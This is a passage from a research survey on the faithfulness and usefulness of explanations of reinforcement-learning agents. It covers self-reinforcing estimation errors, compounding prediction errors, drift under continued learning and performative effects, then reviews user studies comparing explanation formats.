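An agent's actions determine much of the data it collects, and the people who check its explanations often have only the same data. For example, a robot that always turns right at a junction learns nothing more about the door on the left. This can make an explanation less faithful in four ways. The agent may avoid the situations that would correct it. A slightly wrong forecast may lead into situations that neither the agent nor the forecaster knows. The agent may keep learning after someone has explained its policy. And people or other agents may change what they do because of the agent's behavior or its explanations.

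An explanation that was faithful to yesterday's turn stays faithful to it, whatever happens today. But people also use explanations to predict the next turn and to judge whether the agent chose well. For those purposes, an explanation can go out of date, or stay wrong without anyone noticing.

### The door the robot never tries

If the door is open with probability p, going left takes 14 − 9p steps on average, so the robot goes right whenever its estimate of p is below 4/9. Suppose it tried the door on its first five trips and found it open twice. Its estimate is then 0.4, and it explains its next right turn by saying that going left would take 10.4 steps. If the door is really open 70% of the time, going left would actually take 7.7 on average. The robot wastes an average of 2.3 steps per trip and doesn't find out, because it never goes left again.

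The explanation is faithful, since the robot did compare 10.4 with 10, but it is false of the building. The robot's choice also keeps the error from being corrected. Every later trip takes exactly 10 steps, as the robot predicted, so even a thousand more trips would give neither the robot nor an observer any reason to doubt the 10.4. This error doesn't take much bad luck, since a door that is open 70% of the time has a 16% chance of being shut on at least three of five trips.

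The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the robot thinks the door is open 90% of the time and the truth is 30%, it goes left, keeps meeting a shut door and lowers its estimate. Errors that make an option look too good tend to correct themselves, while errors that make it look too bad can last forever. So when an agent compares its choice with a rejected action, the figure for the rejected action deserves more doubt. (The forecasts by Ruggeri and colleagues were also least accurate for rejected actions.)

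If the robot went left a sixth time and found the door open, its estimate of the chance that the door is open would rise to 3/6. The expected length of a trip to the left would fall to 9.5 steps, and the robot would go left on the next trip too. By its current estimate, trying left once more would add only 0.4 steps on average, but it won't try because it has stopped exploring.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in a commercial video game. Computer-controlled fighters kept attacking twice before using a certain skill, although expert players use it right after the first attack. The engineers estimated how much each input had contributed to the second attack, and the largest contribution came from an input that wrongly marked the skill as unavailable. A bug had kept the game from registering that the fighter was still on the ground. Until the engineers fixed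 the bug, the fighters couldn't learn what the skill would do at that moment. Afterward, they learned the combination. The faithful explanation led the engineers to the false input, but they were looking for a mistake only because they knew how experts play.

### Watching the agent where it doesn't normally go

A well-trained agent that always starts in the same place may take nearly the same route every time, so recordings of its trips reveal little about how it would behave elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) propose recording that missing behavior by running the agent, pausing it at a random moment, letting a second policy steer it somewhere new, and then handing control back. Because the second policy uses ordinary actions, the user sees only situations that the agent could reach.

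They tested this on a grid of four connected rooms, with an agent that usually reached its goal from the room it had trained in but usually failed from another. Online participants watched ten clips of the agent, then saw it in the room where it usually failed and had to pick its real behavior from three possible continuations. Participants were right 36.4% of the time if their clips showed the agent in varied places, 14.6% if the clips showed the moments when it was most certain of its action, and 4% if they were random clips from the training room.

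Guessing would give 33.3%, so people learned almost nothing from the varied clips and were misled by the ordinary ones. One of the two wrong continuations always reached the goal, and people who had only watched the agent succeed probably chose that one. Frost and colleagues had noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. However, each group had only ten members. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference.

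Steering the delivery robot into the left-hand corridor a few times would show an observer that the door is usually open. The robot would improve its own estimate only if it were still learning.

Explainers that learn from recordings are missing the same data as human viewers. Cheng and colleagues point out that some methods for finding a trajectory's most important moments depend heavily on the quality of the recordings they learn from and are of limited use for states that the recordings leave out.

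### Small errors that grow

Suppose a forecast of an agent's next action is right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all of 40 steps right only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), and on average fewer than one of the 40 steps is wrong. But one wrong step can put the robot in the wrong corridor in the forecast, and later steps may then be wrong too. If every step after the first mistake is wrong, the average rises to about 13 steps out of 40.

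Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyze this problem for programs that learn to imitate an expert. The learner trains on situations the expert got into, and there it errs with probability ε. Over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, its expected total cost J is at most

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For 40 steps and an error rate of 2%, the bound on the extra cost is 32. In some tasks, the extra cost actually grows with the square of the number of steps.

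Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data in the situations the learner reaches. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then acts by itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats. The learner then does worse than the expert by roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over right afterwards. In a building where a wrong turn adds 2 steps, u is 2, and the 32 shrinks to 1.6. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

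*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the square isn't inevitable even without DAgger. It considers learners that train on log loss, which penalizes a learner more the less probability it assigned to each of the expert's actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations such a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the length of each demonstration.

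These results matter for explanation because a readable model of an agent is also an imitator, with the agent as its expert. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a variant of DAgger called VIPER to turn a neural network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The network can supply its action for any state the tree reaches, as often as necessary. VIPER also favors states where more is at stake, picking each with a probability proportional to

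V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of continuing with the network's policy, and the minimum is over all actions. At the robot's junction, this is −7.7 − (−10) = 2.3. In a corridor where every action is equally good, it is 0, and VIPER ignores that state.

With fewer than 1,000 nodes, the trees got perfect scores on cart-pole, a simplified version of Pong, and Atari Pong. For Atari Pong, they were given the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the image. They were about a tenth the size of trees trained with plain DAgger. Bastani and colleagues could also prove how the trees would behave. In simplified Pong, a checking program first found a case in which the tree missed the ball. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the program proved that the tree never loses.

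Such a proof applies only to the tree, not to the network it came from. Nor does a perfect score make the tree a faithful explanation of the network. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one imitator almost always agrees with the expert but earns nothing, while another disagrees on a fixed share of steps, however long the task, and earns nearly the maximum. Favoring high-stakes choices makes sense for a tree that will replace the network, but if the tree is meant to explain the network, a user may ask about the low-stakes choices that VIPER neglected. Some policies also can't be approximated well by any small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted policy performs poorly when a tree approximates the expert poorly.

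The assumption of independent errors also fails for language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that they make more mistakes when the record they work from contains their own earlier mistakes. Prompting the models to check their work didn't fully solve this. Showing a model only its latest few turns helped considerably, but the task didn't require it to remember anything older. Household tasks do require this, and Mehta and Datta's agent did much worse on them when it lost its old messages.

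### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent that has learned by imitation can also draw wrong conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was, so the box the expert chose always contained it. The model doesn't know where the prize is and picks each box half the time. Once it has picked one, it predicts a prize with certainty because a prize followed every choice in its data, but the correct probability is still 1/2.

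Suppose the delivery robot now imitates a caretaker who checks the door every morning and goes left only if it is open. The robot can't check the door, but it goes left on 70% of its trips, as the caretaker did, and infers from its own left turn that the door is open. "I went left because the door is open" would be a true explanation of the caretaker's turn. For the robot, it reverses cause and effect, since the robot believes the door is open because it went left. The door is actually shut on 30% of the trips when the robot goes left.

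Failure doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In a second example, an expert chooses among five slot machines, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model treats its own choice of a machine as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this machine, rather than any given other one, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the model multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so they still end up twice as high as before the choice. In three sample runs of 20 rounds each, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine twice, while a model that drew conclusions only from the payouts ended up favoring the best machine all three times.

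The solution resembles DAgger, because the expert has to show what it would have done at each point of the learner's own run, but it is needed for a different reason. DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas this mistake remains even with perfect predictions and unlimited recordings if the expert knew something the learner can't observe. The mistake becomes negligible if the learner's observations reveal what the expert knew, for example if the robot can see the door from the junction. Ortega and colleagues add that if a language model's text enters its own training data, further training will confirm its false beliefs.

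### Explaining an agent that is still learning

Suppose the robot tries the door again and raises its estimate to 0.5. From then on it turns left, and anyone who relies on yesterday's explanation will expect it to turn right.

Very few experiments have examined whether explanations of reinforcement-learning agents stay accurate while the agent keeps learning. In one of them, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trained explainers, programs that estimate Shapley values, alongside a DQN agent on a code-breaking game and a small grid world. The explainers' errors jumped whenever the agent's policy changed quickly. Updating the explainers more often than the agent, up to 50 times as often, generally made these jumps smaller. It did not do so for explanations of behavior in the grid world, where errors were small anyway and may have come from off-policy data.

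That experiment tests whether an explainer can adapt as an agent changes, not whether an old explanation still applies. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) offers some evidence on the second question from other kinds of models. It applied an old model's explanations to a newer model. Altering the top five features from the newer model's own explanation changed that model's score by 25% to 30% more than altering the top five from the old explanation. The old explanations still did far better than random features, and the gap between old and new explanations didn't widen as the data drifted further.

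Counterfactual explanations may be more fragile because they often describe a case that only just gets a different decision, and a small change in the model can reverse that decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026), even counterfactuals designed to be robust often stopped working after the model was updated, although they failed less often when the drift was mild.

A model's explanations can also change along with its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behavior and mixed in other training that changed that behavior. The explanations used as training examples stayed the same, but the models' own explanations shifted to match their new behavior. This is encouraging for an agent that explains its current policy, but it doesn't help with questions about what the agent did under an earlier one.

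*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) suggests a simple way to notice that explanations are changing. After each pass through the training data, one ranks the words of each test input by importance, and compares the ranking with the previous one:

drift = 1 − (rank correlation between the two rankings)

The average drift over all test inputs is near 0 when the explanations have settled. Low drift doesn't mean they are faithful, since an explainer that gave the same ranking regardless of the model would have no drift.

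### When people react

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are about. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result when people act on that model. The model θ\* is performatively stable, or a stable point, if

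θ\* = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ\*)

Retraining a stable model on the data it has caused produces the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that such a model's optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". The robot that never tries the door is in much the same position, although nobody reacts to the robot.

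A stable model need not be the best one. The best model has the lowest expected loss on the data it brings about, D(θ), so finding it requires accounting for how changing the model changes the data.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to agents, whose policies can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A self-driving car, for example, may change how pedestrians behave. A policy is stable if, in the environment that results from using it, no other policy would earn more reward.

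Suppose the staff prop the door open on 70% of days if the robot regularly goes left, but on only 30% if it doesn't. Both of the robot's policies are then stable. If it regularly goes left, that route averages 7.7 steps, while the right takes 10. If it regularly goes right, a trip to the left would average 11.3. A robot that has settled on the right can therefore explain its choice by saying that going left would take 11.3 steps on average, and this time the figure is correct. A few test trips would confirm it. But if the robot switched to the left for good, the staff would adapt, and its trips would soon average 7.7 steps.

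Or suppose the robot gets in the staff's way, so they leave the door open on 30% of days if it goes left and on 70% if it goes right. Then neither policy is stable. If the robot receives data on how often the door is open and retrains on it, it will switch back and forth, and each explanation will be true when the robot gives it but false once the staff have reacted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a certain amount) and the data change only a little when the model does. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for agents, with a penalty term that keeps a small change in the environment from causing a large change in the policy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*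 (2026) adds that when such conditions don't hold, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

The environment may also take time to respond, as *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) assumes. If the staff need a month to change their habits, even a week of test trips to the left would seem to confirm the 11.3. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for such agents all looked for a stable policy rather than the best one.

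People may react to the explanation as well. If the robot announces that it will go through the door, a colleague may hear this and open the door, which makes the announcement come true. There seem to be no experiments that re-test an agent's explanations after users have acted on them. The nearest evidence is about classifiers. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies advice to rejected applicants on what to change. Suppose a bank's model has learned that people with savings accounts repay more often, so the bank advises applicants to open one. Many do, without becoming any better at repaying. The retrained model gives savings accounts less weight and rejects these applicants again. In the study, advice to change features that don't cause the outcome often stopped working once people had followed it.

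### What faithfulness scores can detect

The most common way to score an agent's explanations resembles the tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers remove either the features or states that an explanation marks as critical, or only the uncritical ones, and measure how much worse the agent performs.

Xiong and colleagues built XRL-Bench to compare explanation methods on such tests. For two of its five scores, the benchmark sets features to a neutral value such as zero and checks how often the agent still takes the same action. The agent should rarely do so when the features are important and often when they are not. For two more, it adds a little noise to important or unimportant features and measures how much the network's output changes. For the last, it measures how much the explanation itself changes when the input changes slightly.

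These scores can rank methods differently. On Lunar Lander, hiding the features that TabularSHAP ranked highest left the action unchanged in 12% of cases on average, compared with 32% for TabularLIME, so TabularSHAP did better by that measure. But TabularLIME did better when noise was added to the important features, which changed the output by 6.2, compared with 5.3 for TabularSHAP. Setting a feature to zero can also create situations that never occur, such as a spacecraft at ground level that is still falling fast. The network's response to those may reveal little about its ordinary choices.

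Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, instead test whether an explanation predicts what the agent will do in new situations. Their CRAFTER-XAI-Bench uses three agents trained on the same open-world survival game. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. In some states two of them take the same action for different reasons, so an explanation based on general knowledge of the game will be wrong about at least one of them. A language model derives five predictions from each explanation about what the agent would do if the state were changed in specific ways. A program then makes the changes and runs the agent to check the predictions.

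The benchmark has 41 questions. Several systems in which a language model writes the explanation scored between 0.14 and 0.18, although their answers were almost perfectly fluent and relevant. A display of raw results from explanation tools scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues' system, which tests each claim in its draft on the agent and drops those that fail, scored 0.46. The language model scored 0.18 when merely asked to reconsider its draft. On questions about the agent's future plan, Kim and colleagues' system scored 0.48 and the others scored 0.11 to 0.17.

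The new system has an advantage because it checks its claims with the same kind of edited states that the benchmark uses for scoring. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare it with another system that got the same number of extra trials on the agent but didn't aim them at particular claims. Each prediction covers only one action after an edit, so a good score on questions about plans doesn't show that the later steps of a plan are right.

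Both benchmarks use agents that have stopped learning and environments in which nobody reacts. A robot that has the wrong estimate of the door could do well on either. Changing its estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 would make it turn left, just as its explanation implies, so the explanation would pass as faithful, and no score would show that 0.4 is wrong. Detecting each problem takes a different test:

| Problem | Test that would detect it |
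|---|---|
| The agent avoids what would correct it | Force the rejected action in the real environment many times and compare the results with the stated value |
| Small errors grow | Score whole forecasts by length, letting each one continue from its own predicted states |
| The agent keeps learning | Repeat the predictions about edited states after every update |
| People react | Repeat the tests after people have acted on the explanation, and compare with a place where nobody heard it |

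*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this question. It checks its estimates of an agent's future risk while an attacker interferes with the agent's actions and pushes it into situations it would normally avoid. The estimates were off by up to 33.5%. But this method, too, assumes that the policy stays fixed.

### How plans, values and counterfactuals hold up

The robot with the wrong estimate of the door would look most reliable if it explained itself by its plan, because "I will take the right-hand route" comes true on every trip and doesn't reveal the mistake. Its values do show the mistake, so a caretaker who hears "10.4 steps" can object. Simulating a counterfactual trip with the robot's own estimate repeats the error. Making that trip in the real building reveals the error, but the result, an average of 7.7 steps, isn't the robot's reason for going right.

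Small errors affect long plans most, because every step has to be right. A value doesn't specify any steps, so it may be nearly correct even if the robot takes a wrong turn and recovers. Counterfactuals start with an action the agent wouldn't normally take, so a forecaster that is right 98% of the time on ordinary trips may do worse from the first step.

When the agent keeps learning, its plans and values can go out of date at different times. If the robot's estimate of the door falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected cost of going left rises from 7.7 to 8.6, but its plan to go left doesn't change. If the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.44, the cost rises only from 9.95 to 10.04, but the plan reverses. A counterfactual can change even when the agent's choice doesn't, because it also depends on what the agent would do later on a route it didn't take.

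Plans are the easiest explanations for other people to act on, so they are the most likely to become true or false because someone heard them. Values and counterfactuals hold only while people behave as they do now. If the staff prop the door open for a robot that uses it, the answer to "Why don't you go left?" depends on whether the user means going left today, which would take 11.3 steps on average, or going left from now on, which would take 7.7.

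## Which explanations help people understand an agent?

Researchers have shown people explanations of learned agents and asked them to identify an agent's goal, rank its preferences, predict its next action or work out why it failed. The most helpful explanation depended on the task, and people were poor judges of which ones had helped them. None of these studies tested what people understand when a learned agent states a plan and then visibly abandons it. The closest experiment measured people's trust in a robot that followed a script.

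### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first received 1 point for every dot it ate. The second received 1 point for every energy pill or ghost it ate, and it could eat ghosts only for a short time after a pill. The third received 0.5 points for every step it stayed alive, and the fourth lost 0.5 points for every such step, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behavior, and had to pick that agent's goal from the four.

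The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- A video of similar past behavior. The program finds a situation from the agent's training that resembles the present one, and plays what the agent did next.
- A forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, in words and a chart, based on Temporal Reward Decomposition.
- A sentence that names the agent's next action.
- A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the next action.

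The 100 participants each answered four questions about each kind of explanation. Guessing would give 25%. They were right 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with the reward forecasts, 28.7% with the next action in words and 22.5% with the saliency maps. Only with the videos did they do better than guessing for every goal, scoring from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that ate pills and ghosts.

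The saliency maps misled people. For all four agents, the most common answer was wrong. For example, participants most often mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for the one that ate dots. Towers and colleagues suspect that people and networks focus on different things when pursuing the same goal.

### Neither leading method states a plan

The two best methods deal with the future, while the other two deal only with the next action. However, the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that agents should explain themselves by their plans.

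The videos show recorded behavior, not what the agent expects to happen. For the delivery robot, such a video would show an earlier trip from the same junction. The door might have been open on that trip and be shut today. The recording might also date from early in training, when the robot still turned right. A robot that turns left out of habit, without any plan, could produce the same video.

The videos were the only explanations that showed the agent moving, which alone may explain their success. A person who watches Ms. Pacman chase ghosts for a few seconds can work out the goal without being told anything about the agent's expected future. No group watched randomly chosen clips, so it is unclear how much choosing clips of similar situations helped. The method also depends on finding such clips. In the experiment by Frost and colleagues, clips from an agent's familiar surroundings misled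 people about what it would do elsewhere.

The reward forecasts did well mainly on one goal. Participants recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but they recognized the other three agents only about 30% of the time on average. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus signs and ignore the timing of the rewards. Someone who did this every time, and guessed among the other three goals whenever the rewards were positive, would answer 50% of the questions correctly. Participants scored 34.9%, which means many of them can't have used even the sign.

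Descriptions of the next action also had one good result, 46.5% accuracy for the agent that was trying to survive. But participants chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions with this kind of explanation, so they would often have been right about that agent regardless of the explanation.

### Ranking an agent's preferences

Reward bars, the charts that split a Q-value by kind of reward, are better suited to showing which of two rewards matters more to an agent. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people about agents that drove on a highway and 159 about agents that played Pacman. Some participants saw a policy summary, a selection of moments when the agent's choice mattered a lot, and others saw moments picked at random. Half of the groups also saw reward bars.

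The bars improved people's rankings in both games, but showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pacman. Overall, the bars and important moments together weren't significantly better than the bars alone, though the combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People's average score for this agent was 0.55 with bars and important moments, and 0.44 with bars and random moments. Without bars, the average was 0.26 with important moments and 0.18 with random ones.

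The groups with bars saw still images, while the groups without them saw videos. So people did better here when they saw less of the agent's behavior, although in the Ms. Pacman study people did best with videos. The different tasks probably explain the different results. A chart with a tall bar for speed and a short one for lane changes almost shows the answer, and Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited their task too well.

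Amitai and colleagues tested whether COViz, which shows the agent's course beside the one after a different action, helps with the same task. In their first study, 115 people each saw one format for three highway agents. In the second, 49 people saw a different format for each agent. The scores are the average share of correct comparisons:

| Format | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |
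| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Policy summary only | 0.31 | not tested |

Combining COViz with the bars was significantly better than using either alone, and the difference between the two was not significant. A video of the car in another lane shows a consequence of the rejected action, but not whether the agent rejected the action because of the lane or the lower speed. The bars show which reason applied, but on their own they don't show what the car would have done.

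The bars in both papers came from HRA, so they were faithful but could poorly predict the rewards the agents later collected, as with the agent that kept walking into a wall. The experiments couldn't have revealed such errors because participants had to identify the agent's priorities, not predict its rewards.

### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw its choice with reward bars, saliency maps, both, or no explanation. Because any explanation came after the prediction, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new situation.

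No explanation format was best overall, and nobody's predictions improved with practice. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. At three others, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these three, a participant without explanations was right by picking the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

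But people needed explanations for some decisions. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got one of these wrong, apparently because they didn't realize how heavily the agent weighed its own health. The few people who had seen both formats and got it right seem to have combined them.

When participants later described how the agent made its decisions, those who had seen both formats did significantly better than those who had seen neither. Eight participants noticed that the agent gave far too much weight to the risk of harming its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values still included random attacks on friends that it no longer made, like the falls in the cliff example. A test of only the next action could easily miss this flaw, because the agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option.

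Alabdulkarim and colleagues found a clearer advantage for one format. Their 81 participants had to predict whether an agent would go up or down around a wall to reach its goal. In the first of three rounds, everyone was wrong by design, because the researchers decided which colored objects were dangerous only after the participant had chosen. The other two rounds kept to that decision. Both predictions were correct for:

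- 18 of 21 people who read experiential explanations, which compare the two routes by how close they come to each source of reward
- 14 of 21 who saw the average Q-value of each route
- 12 of 19 who saw a map of the agent's values
- 11 of 20 who saw only which way the agent had gone.

Only the difference between the first group and the last was statistically significant. To predict correctly, people needed to know which color was dangerous, and the experiential explanation included this in phrases such as "dangerous blue obstacles". The Q-values showed only that one route was worth, say, 9.85 and the other 9.69. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to name what makes a route bad, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual route itself helped. The explanations also weren't fully faithful, since the agent doesn't use the influence predictors.

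### Finding the cause of a failure

The largest benefit came from a study in which people had to diagnose an agent's mistakes. Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a simulated kitchen with strange recipes, then tampered with the kitchen by removing an object the agent didn't need, or by moving, blocking or removing one it did. The agents had never encountered such changes, and the researchers had trained them to be brittle so that they would fail.

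All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture, generated by the reverse world model, of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right:

| Change to the kitchen | With pictures | Without |
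|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Needed object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

People who had the pictures were no slower and reported a lower mental workload. However, the comparison group had no picture of the kitchen as the agent knew it. People with the generated pictures could look for the difference between them and the snapshots, and an ordinary screenshot of the original kitchen might have helped them just as much. The researchers had also picked out the moment when the agent went wrong and shown it in one of the four snapshots. Someone with a real malfunctioning robot would first have to find that moment.

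### Why the best format depends on the task

| Task | What did best | What it competed with |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the goal | Videos of similar past behavior | Reward forecasts, next actions, saliency maps |
| Rank preferences | Reward bars, and in one paper bars with COViz | Policy summaries, COViz alone |
| Predict the next action | No overall winner in one study, experiential explanations in another | Reward bars and saliency maps in the first, Q-values and value maps in the second |
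| Describe how the agent decides | Reward bars with saliency maps | No explanation |
| Diagnose a failure | Pictures of the situation the agent needed | No explanation |

In most of these cases, the best explanation nearly stated the answer to the researchers' question. The bars displayed preferences, the experiential explanations named the danger, and the generated pictures showed the kitchen before someone tampered with it. These results are useful to a designer who knows what users will want to find out, but they are much weaker evidence about which format would help with a question nobody anticipated.

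No study compared the winning formats on the same task. All the studies used games or simple simulations, and most participants were laypeople. A developer who works with an agent for months might learn to read a format that would confuse someone who has only 14 minutes with it, the median time people spent on the Ms. Pacman survey.

### Confidence and preference are poor guides

Participants in the Ms. Pacman study rated their confidence after each answer. The table groups the answers they called "confident" or "very confident", and adds their average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well they understood the agent's goal from each kind of explanation:

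| Explanation | Confident answers | Of these, correct | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behavior | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the videos, people were at least somewhat more accurate when they felt more confident. When the explanation described the next action in words, their most confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time. People rated this format almost as highly as the videos, although their answers with it were barely better than guessing. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although that format came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how easy or understandable they found an explanation. A short sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, but it is compatible with all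 four goals.

Amitai and colleagues found a similar mismatch between people's preferences and their scores. In their second study, most participants ranked the format that led to the lowest scores, COViz, first (57%) and the one that led to the highest, the combination, last (53%). Participants always saw the combination after the other formats, which may have affected their ranking. But even in the first study, where each person saw only one format, the more accurate groups weren't significantly more confident or satisfied. Septon and colleagues also found that people were more accurate with reward bars than with videos, but not more confident.

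This makes it hard to draw conclusions from surveys of what people like. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for an agent that had to avoid traps and a monster, and asked which one better helped them understand its behavior. People preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave ample information. The survey didn't test whether the explanations improved their understanding. In such a simple task, the next action was usually obvious, so an explanation of it may have seemed pointless. Anderson and colleagues found that more information sometimes made people's predictions worse.

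Ratings and accuracy do sometimes agree. People who got pictures of the expected kitchen were more accurate and more satisfied than the others. They also trusted the agent more, though they had just watched it fail four times. That is a doubtful benefit, because an explanation that shows how easily an agent fails should arguably make people more careful with it.

### When a robot departs from the agreed plan

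Researchers have also measured trust when a robot changes its plan. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The participants first rehearsed a route over a bridge and learned that they had to keep to it strictly. On the actual mission, the robot left the route before the river came into view. It gave half of the participants regular spoken updates and told them that the river had dried up and it had found a faster way. It said nothing to the other half.

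Trust fell when the robot changed course silently but stayed stable when it explained why, leaving the two groups 1.2 points apart on a scale from 1 to 7 just after the turn. The regular updates alone probably didn't cause this difference, because the robot also gave them during the rehearsal, when the groups trusted it about equally.

At the end, half of each group learned that the shortcut had worked, and the rest learned that the riverbed was full of quicksand and the mission had failed. Trust was then 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, and 0.8 points higher if the robot had explained itself. A robot that makes a good decision but has bad luck may therefore lose trust even if it explains its reasons, as the delivery robot might when the door happens to be shut.

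When the mission failed, the robot's explanation was also wrong, because the river hadn't fully dried up. Kox and colleagues found no sign that explaining helped less in this case, but with only about 20 people in each group, they could have missed a difference. People can evidently keep trusting a robot because of an explanation that turns out to be false. The experiment also can't show whether the explanation was faithful, because the researchers programmed both the route and the messages in advance.

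The benefit of an explanation may also take time to appear. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that refused to help them right away. Trust dropped about as much with an explanation as without one, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained itself. This robot refused to change its priorities, whereas the one on the military mission changed its route unasked. People may take a refusal more personally, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

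Showing people a plan in advance can also lead them to trust an agent too much. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, on six everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Some participants could change the plan or intervene while the agent carried it out. This helped them repair bad plans and fix errors, but it made the plans worse on some tasks and didn't help them judge when to trust the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

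### The missing experiment

An experiment on abandoned plans would need a learned agent that actually revises its plan, and questions that test people's understanding of the agent as well as their trust in it. With the delivery robot, one group might hear "I will go through the door". A second might hear the same thing, and also that the robot will turn back if the door is shut. A third might hear that going left takes 7.7 steps on average and going right takes 10. All three groups would then watch the robot find the door shut.

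Before the robot moves again, the researchers could ask people what it will do next. Afterwards, they could ask whether the left turn was a mistake and which way the robot will go tomorrow. People who heard only the simple plan might expect the robot to wait at the door, or conclude from its return that it had chosen badly. Those who heard the averages might judge the choice correctly but be surprised when the robot comes back. These are guesses, and existing studies give no reason to be confident in them.

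The experiment could also vary why the plan changes, since a shut door, a better route found on the map and overnight retraining have different implications for the next trip. It could measure trust with a task like the one in *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), where people decide whether to monitor a robot that may take either the route they expect or a more efficient one they don't. They lose points if they don't monitor the robot and it fails to reach its goal. Offering a similar choice before each of the delivery robot's later trips would show whether people check on it more often after it has changed its plan, and whether they check on the trips where checking is worthwhile.
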